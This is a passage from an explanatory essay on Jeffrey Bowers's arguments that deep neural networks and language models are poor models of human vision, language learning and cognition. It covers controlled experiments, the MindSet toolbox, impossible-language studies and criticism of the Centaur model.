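The gloss study is probably the most interesting of these, because the network reproduced human mistakes that its designers had not built in. The result about shape features is less secure. Biscione and colleagues found the effect in the most favourable layer of each network, but across all layers, responses to the two kinds of change largely overlapped.

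Bowers rejects some other reported similarities. Jacob and others found that a network followed Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable change in something is a constant proportion of its size. Bowers and colleagues object that this held for the length of lines but not for brightness, and only in the network's late layers, whereas in people the effect arises early in vision. They apply a stricter standard here than to the successes they accept, but the objection is reasonable because the claim was that the network resembled human vision in this respect.

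His group has also tried to remove some of the differences between DNNs and people. DNNs can memorise arbitrary category labels for about a million images of random static, which no person could do. Tsvetkov, Bowers and others gave networks noisy units, a bottleneck resembling the optic nerve, and a limit on how active each unit could become. The modified networks learned real images much more easily than static, as people do, but they became no better at recognising degraded images.

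### Whether larger networks are more human

The main objection to this evidence is that the failures are specific to particular networks, many of them now old. Wichmann and colleagues raised it in their commentary on the target article, pointing to very large models whose behaviour matches people's more closely. Wichmann and Geirhos complained in a longer review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), that vision scientists still used AlexNet a decade after its release, although newer networks were more humanlike on most measures.

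The evidence partly supports both sides. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were nearly as good as people at recognising distorted pictures, and two were better overall, but none came close to people on blurred images. Even the best networks matched people on which images were hard only about half as closely as people matched one another. Wichmann and Geirhos concluded that deep neural networks were "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects.

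In another commentary on the target article, Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre reported that networks match people less well as they become more accurate. They are concerned with visual strategy, such as which parts of an image a network relies on, while Wichmann and colleagues look mostly at the choices and errors that networks make. The two groups' findings seem to conflict, but a larger network could give more human-like answers while relying less on the parts of the image that people use. That would fit Bowers's point that similar answers do not imply similar mechanisms, though Linsley and Serre concluded that better training data and learning methods could fix the problem.

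How a network is trained may matter more than its size. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* tested networks trained on sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement. These networks matched 350 people at judging 3D shape without training on the task, and they also predicted people's errors and reaction times. Standard vision networks do much worse on the same test. The target article had cited evidence that networks trained on ImageNet do not represent 3D shape. This result suggests that they failed because they learned from single photographs.

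Bowers can fairly answer the complaint about old networks by pointing out that researchers had called those same networks the best models of human vision. His experiments are evidence against that claim, but much weaker evidence against a 2026 network that nobody has tested in the same way. Large training sets also make some tests easier to pass. People can recognise line drawings the first time they see any, whereas a training set of billions of images from the web probably includes many drawings.

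### MindSet, a toolbox of controlled tests

To make such testing easier, Bowers's group built MindSet: Vision, a free collection of images and code based on 30 psychological findings. It covers low- and mid-level vision, such as how people group dots or complete a partly hidden shape, as well as visual illusions and object recognition. Researchers can also generate new images with different sizes, colours and other settings. There are three ways to score a network:

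1. Give it familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as dotted outlines, and count how many it classifies correctly.
2. Show it pairs of images and measure how similar its internal activity is for each pair. If people find one change more noticeable than another, that change should also make a larger difference inside the network.
3. Train a small extra network, called a decoder, to read a property such as the length of a line from the main network's activity. Then show it an illusion and see whether its estimates are wrong in the way people's are.

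Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks on nine of the experiments. People recognise more than 90 percent of the objects in the line drawings, silhouettes, dotted outlines and pictures made of small characters or line segments. The networks did much worse on all of these, and worst when they had to assemble the shape from dots or texture. Most networks showed some sign of completing partly hidden shapes, but the effect was tiny and varied from layer to layer.

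The results on illusions are poor evidence about whether the networks show the same illusions as people. The networks mostly failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. Most did misjudge the two equal arcs of the Jastrow illusion in the same direction as people. But many of the decoders gave absurd estimates, some up to ten times the true size, and Biscione and colleagues say the decoders may have been too simple or had too little training.

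MindSet does not include a set of human responses for each experiment. Biscione and colleagues argue that the direction of each effect is well established, and that a fixed human dataset would tempt researchers to compete for the best score on it. They also have "no doubt" that someone can build DNNs that succeed on many of the tests, which is more optimistic than the target article.

Multimodal models, which take both images and text, have passed some of these experiments. Biscione and colleagues report that GPT-4 mistook a textured banana for a crescent moon or a pair of scissors. In 2025 Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested several later models, including GPT-4o, on 22 of the 30 experiments. These models did much better on silhouettes, dotted outlines and textured pictures, but still fell short of people on many aspects of low- and mid-level vision. GPT-4o is now old, so the remaining failures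 may not apply to current models.

### The complaint about reviewers

Bowers thinks researchers run few tests of this kind because journals and conferences discourage them. He says that when a study finds differences between networks and people, reviewers and editors often dismiss it as "negative results" and ask for a "solution", meaning a model that does behave like people. In a comment on Error Statistics in January 2026, he wrote that the conference NeurIPS had rejected MindSet twice and ICLR had rejected it once. One reviewer had objected that the tests did not make clear how to improve the models. Bowers replied that it will be hard to build better models if researchers cannot publish the flaws in existing ones.

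Some of Bowers's critics think lists of failures are less informative than he supposes. Michael Tarr called his commentary on the target article "My pet pig won't fly and I want a refund", suggesting that Bowers was complaining about networks failing at something nobody should have expected of them. Love and Mok took their title from a 1973 paper in which Allen Newell warned that psychologists could test one isolated question after another without arriving at a theory of the mind. They think a checklist of laboratory findings carries the same risk. But Tarr's point is weaker against papers that called DNNs the best models of human vision.

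Deborah Mayo sided with Bowers in her post, though as an outsider to the field. She suggested calling these studies "falsifying results" because the usual term can be confused with null results in statistics. A null result often means only that a study failed to detect an effect. But when people respond to a change in relations and a network does not, the experiment has found a difference. If the experiment is sound, that difference is evidence against the claim that the two work alike.

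The evidence for a bias is mostly anecdotal. Bowers quotes many reviews, but leading conferences reject most of what they receive, and he offers no comparison with similar papers that report agreement between networks and people. Studies that find differences do get published. His own appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* and the *Journal of Vision*, among other places. The texture study by Geirhos and colleagues appeared at ICLR, one of the conferences that rejected MindSet. However, that paper also showed how to reduce the texture bias and improve the network's accuracy, the kind of solution Bowers says reviewers want.

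## How he extends the argument to language models

LLMs write fluent, mostly grammatical text, and some researchers take this as evidence about how people learn language. Bowers replies, as he does about vision, that only controlled experiments can show whether a model works the way people do. His best-known experiment on language involved changing the language.

### Teaching a network an impossible language

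Noam Chomsky has long argued that children are born with a Universal Grammar, which limits the forms a human language can take and so lets children learn language quickly. If he is right, there should be impossible languages, artificial ones whose rules occur in no human language and which children could not learn in the normal way. One example is a language that makes a sentence negative by adding a word after the third word, whatever the third word is. A network with no Universal Grammar should have no special trouble learning such a rule.

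Mitchell and Bowers (2020), in *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously*, tested this with a recurrent network, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time. They altered English instead of inventing a language. As Quanta Magazine (2025) explains, a new language would differ from English in so many ways that nobody could tell which differences made it easier or harder to learn. They trained the network on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, either unaltered or changed in one of three ways. In each altered version, a sentence begins as ordinary English, a marker appears at a random point, and the words after it follow a strange rule.

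| Language | Example | Correct verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% |
| Reversed | The man whose dog MARKER apples likes barks | 79.3% |
| Repeated | The dog MARKER bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% |
| Shuffled | The man whose dog MARKER and copy Simpson | 75.6% |

In the reversed language, the words after the marker appear in reverse order, so "barks", which belongs with "dog", ends up beyond "likes", which belongs with "man". In the repeated language, one word appears 23 times before the sentence resumes. In the shuffled language, every word after the marker stands for another word, as in a code.

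Mitchell and Bowers tested the network on number agreement. It read the start of a sentence and had to score the correct form of the verb, singular or plural, higher than the wrong one. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. None of the differences in accuracy between the languages was statistically significant, and they concluded that the network has no bias towards the kinds of grammar that human languages use.

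The reversed language supports this conclusion best, since the network's average score on it matched its average on ordinary English. The repeated language is weaker evidence because the network scored six points lower on it, and a study with only a handful of training runs could easily miss a real difference of that size.

Mitchell and Bowers also examined how the network stored what it had learned. It handled singular and plural well in individual sentences but had no unified concept of agreement, and it used much the same connections for natural and unnatural structures. They contrasted this result with a 2003 brain-scanning study by Musso and others, who taught German speakers versions of Italian and Japanese that mixed real rules with impossible ones. Activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, increased as people learned the real rules but not as they learned the impossible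 ones.

### Which impossible languages are hard

In a 2023 New York Times article, Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", and linked to Mitchell and Bowers's paper. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) pointed out that this was the only experiment Chomsky and his allies had cited, and that it could not settle the question alone. They ran a larger experiment with GPT-2, which is closer in design to current LLMs.

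They trained copies of GPT-2 on English and on more than a dozen variants, and tracked perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts what comes next. Some variants reordered the words of a sentence such as "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", either at random or by a fixed rule. Others reversed all or part of the sentence. In the counting languages, the verb lost its ending, and a marker for singular or plural appeared four words later, after "bookshelf".

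The version closest to English always had the lowest perplexity, but the gaps varied a great deal:

- The random shuffle was hardest. Next came a shuffle that used a different fixed order for each length of sentence.
- Shuffles within small blocks of text came next, and were easier when the blocks were shorter.
- The reversed languages were much closer to their English-like control.
- The counting languages hardly differed from theirs.

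A finer test did find a difference between the counting languages and their control. GPT-2 learned to predict a marker four words after the verb, but less confidently than one right beside the verb. Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has difficulty learning impossible languages, contrary to what Chomsky had said.

Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same results. They argue that a random shuffle has no word order to learn, and that a shuffle with a different order for each sentence length amounts to many random languages at once, so any learner would find these hard, with or without a Universal Grammar. They add that, according to the mathematical "no free lunch" theorems, a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They conclude that LLMs' failure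 on some impossible languages means little, but that their success on even a few is evidence against them as models of human learning.

They find the same pattern in later studies. Ziv and others reported in 2025 that LLMs learn partially reversed languages without difficulty. Luo, Ramscar and Bradley Love, who is one of Bowers's critics on vision, found that LLMs did equally well with scientific text written forwards and backwards. Xu and colleagues found that some implausible languages were harder to learn, but warned that errors in how they built the languages might explain this.

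In their summary of the 2024 study, Bowers and Mitchell mention only two hard languages, both shuffles of whole sentences. They leave out the shuffles within blocks, which were also harder than English. Each of those applied one fixed reordering to every block, so Bowers and Mitchell's argument about many random languages at once doesn't cover them.

The languages in these studies may also not all be impossible. English written backwards puts verbs before their subjects and prepositions after their nouns, and each of these orders occurs in some human languages. Kallini and colleagues thought its syntax might be plausible. Reversing a sentence from a random point onwards is much stranger, so the models' success with partial reversal is better evidence for Bowers.

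### What language models have to share with people

The exchange continued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, the journal that had published the debate on vision. Futrell and Mahowald, who had both worked on the 2024 study, argued in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025) that LLMs do not replace linguistic theory but can show how a system might learn and represent grammar. Bowers and Mitchell's paper was one of the commentaries, and Futrell and Mahowald's response to the commentators appeared with the full exchange in 2026.

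They think LLMs learn English well partly because they share some biases with human language. One is a bias towards information locality, the tendency for words that predict each other to be close together. People say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", perhaps because "brown" says more about a box than "big" does. A model trained to predict the next word learns connections between nearby words most easily. This explains much of the pattern in the 2024 results, since shuffling a sentence separates related words, while reversing it keeps them together. It also suggests that GPT-2's difficulties had little to do with the phrase structure that Chomsky considers essential.

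Futrell and Mahowald replied to Bowers and Mitchell that all the impossible variants in the 2024 study, not just two, were harder to learn than English. They also denied that a model must fail on impossible languages before linguists can learn from it, and doubted that people would pass such a test. The German speakers in Musso's study learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one.

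On the first point, both sides are describing the same numbers and both are roughly right, since English always came out ahead but sometimes by very little. The human evidence isn't clear enough to support either side's argument. In a 1993 study by Smith and others, adults never mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word of a sentence, although they eventually managed some other unnatural rules. But these adults were all learning a second language, and the dispute is about children learning their first, which nobody can test by raising a child on an impossible language.

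If researchers claim that an LLM learns language as a child does, its success with a truly impossible language is strong evidence against that claim. Futrell and Mahowald claim less, but they do say that LLMs have biases that "align with human language". The small gaps for the reversed and counting languages suggest that this alignment is loose.

Futrell and Mahowald object more broadly to what they call the "As Good As It Gets Assumption", that the limits of today's models are limits of the whole approach. Their example is a small network from the 1980s that learned the past tense of English verbs. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince attacked it in 1988, largely for its odd way of coding the sounds of words. The criticism was correct, but later networks dropped that code. Futrell and Mahowald think that many present complaints, such as those about models' reliance on written English or lack of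 conversation, will also stop applying to later models.

This doesn't affect Bowers and Mitchell's stated conclusion, which is about "current LMs". It matters more for their explanation that the models fail because they lack innate biases for language, since some other change might make the models learn as children do.

### Whether children start with a bias for language

Bowers sets out that explanation in *The successes and failures of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in *Psychological Review* in November 2025. He is responding to studies in which networks seem to learn from roughly what a child experiences. In one, by Vong and colleagues, a network learned to match words with objects from video and sound that a camera on a child's head recorded over about a year and a half. In others, networks learned syntax from about as many words as a child hears in a few years. Some researchers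 concluded that children may need no innate knowledge of language.

Bowers objects that the networks' training and resources are too unlike a child's to support that conclusion. He also gives three signs that networks lack human biases. They succeed with impossible languages. Unlike children, they do not create a well-structured language when exposed only to a degraded one. They also lack a critical period, the early stage of life in which people learn language best.

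The amount of training data is the easiest of these differences to measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*, children hear between two and seven million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by age five. Recent LLMs train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), at least several hundred thousand times as much. An LLM's fluency is therefore weak evidence of what a child could learn without innate help.

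Models trained on less text make the comparison fairer. In the yearly BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on 10 million or 100 million tokens, and the models still learn a good deal of grammar. Gabe Dupre, the encyclopedia's author, thinks these preliminary results offer something to both sides. But a model can train on about as many words as a child hears and still have a very different experience. Mitchell and Bowers's own network went through its 90 million words 40 times, which no child does. On the other hand, a child sees what people are talking about and gets answers, while these models have only text.

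Bowers holds that children need far less data than language models, and infers that children have innate linguistic biases that the networks lack. Futrell and Mahowald accept the gap but see no evidence that linguistic structure is the main thing missing. Networks with built-in grammatical structure, such as those made to process sentences as trees of nested phrases, generalise more as people do and need somewhat less data, but they remain far behind children. Futrell and Mahowald suspect that better general learning methods, or information from sight as well as text, will do more to close the gap.

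Bowers and Mitchell cite a similar result themselves. In 2025, McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network something like a Universal Grammar, and Bowers thinks this made the network little more efficient with data. He presents this as a failure to close the gap. But if adding linguistic biases hardly helps, that is at least some evidence that the gap isn't due to a lack of them. He could answer that nobody has yet added the right biases. That may be true, but his opponents appeal to future models in the same way.

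The other two signs also have more than one possible explanation. In *A promise of LLMs*, another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Wilcox and Newport agree that children make irregular input more regular and that LLMs often do not, but they add that adult learners don't either. Children might therefore do this because of how they learn, for example with a limited memory, and not because of a built-in grammar. Bowers reports that networks resemble people more closely once they have an "innate" prior, but a critical period could also arise because the brain becomes less able to change with age, without any built-in rules of grammar.

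Dupre points out a difficulty for the other side. Researchers who want LLMs to be good models of human language need them to have trouble learning impossible languages, while those who use LLMs to argue against innate grammar need them to start without grammatical biases. Both can be true only if LLMs learn human languages more easily because of a general bias, such as one toward simple or local patterns. Futrell and Mahowald hold this view, and the block shuffle results give it some support.

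### Centaur

Bowers has also criticised Centaur, an LLM that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025 and presented as a model of the mind as a whole. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) describe in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* how Binz's team took Llama 3.1, Meta's LLM with 70 billion parameters, and trained it further on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments that the team wrote out as text, trial by trial. In one experiment, a participant sees a tree with a certain number of leaves and branches, presses a key to plant it or reject it, and learns how many points that earned. Given the record so far, Centaur predicts the next key the participant will press.

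Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the project covered more than 10 million decisions by 60,000 people, and that Centaur was up to 64 percent accurate. The main result was that Centaur predicted people's responses better than psychologists' task-specific models in 159 of the 160 experiments. The team thought Centaur could guide new theories and contribute to a unified theory of cognition.

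Bowers and his co-authors accept the numbers and call Psych-101 a valuable resource. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, they make three criticisms:

1. Nobody put Centaur through severe tests, so it is unclear whether it reproduces the experimental effects that matter to psychological theory.
2. It has none of the basic limits of the human mind, and behaves wildly unlike a person when an experimenter changes the task or gives absurd instructions.
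3. Even if it did behave like a person, its success would not explain anything, because a good prediction is not an explanation.

They supported the second criticism with their own tests. In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a 2025 Science news story, Bowers reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond if prompted to. He called the model "absurd" and concluded that nobody can trust it to generalise beyond its training data.

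Neither result is surprising in an LLM, which has access to every digit in its input and presumably generates a reaction time the same way it generates any other number. But a theory of memory has to explain why people can recall only about seven digits, and Centaur has no mechanism that would impose such a limit. The tests are therefore good evidence against Centaur as a general model of the mind. They provide less evidence about how well it predicts experiments like those in Psych-101.

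Part of Binz's case for Centaur, as he told *Science*, is that researchers could try out an experiment on it before running it on people, or use it to develop new theories. To be useful for trying out experiments, Centaur only has to predict people's behavior well, whatever its mechanism. But researchers would mostly want to try out new experiments, and Bowers's tests suggest that Centaur can go badly wrong when the task is unfamiliar.

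*Not Even Wrong* (2025) takes the third criticism further, arguing that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that did not come from people, whereas a theory of cognition should rule some behaviour out.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) later tested what Centaur uses to make its predictions. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and altered its input in three separate ways: removing the instructions, removing everything except the record of keys pressed, and replacing the instructions with an order always to answer "J".

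With no instructions or the false ones, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks. With only the keys, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice. These patterns are much like the shortcuts that Bowers found in vision networks.

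The result is less damning than it sounds. Centaur did significantly worse in every altered condition than with the original text, so it was using some of the missing information. Removing the instructions also left the description of each trial, and a reader could often work out the task from that. Participants' recorded responses made it clear that they were not following the order to press J, so a good predictor would rely on those responses instead of the order. The test does show that Centaur isn't simulating someone who reads the instructions and obeys them.

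Da Pelo and colleagues tested whether Centaur's special training was necessary. They used the two-step task, in which one choice leads, with some element of chance, to a second choice that may bring a reward. Psychologists use this task to distinguish planning from habit, and the Centaur team had used it to compare the model with human behaviour and brain activity. Other LLMs that had not been trained on the task and received only a description of its structure came close to Centaur's fit to human behaviour, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. LLMs without the special training could also match human brain scans closely. This is only one task of 160, but the Centaur team had relied on it for some of their strongest claims. If several differently trained models fit the data about equally well, the fit gives little reason to think that any one of them works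 as people do.
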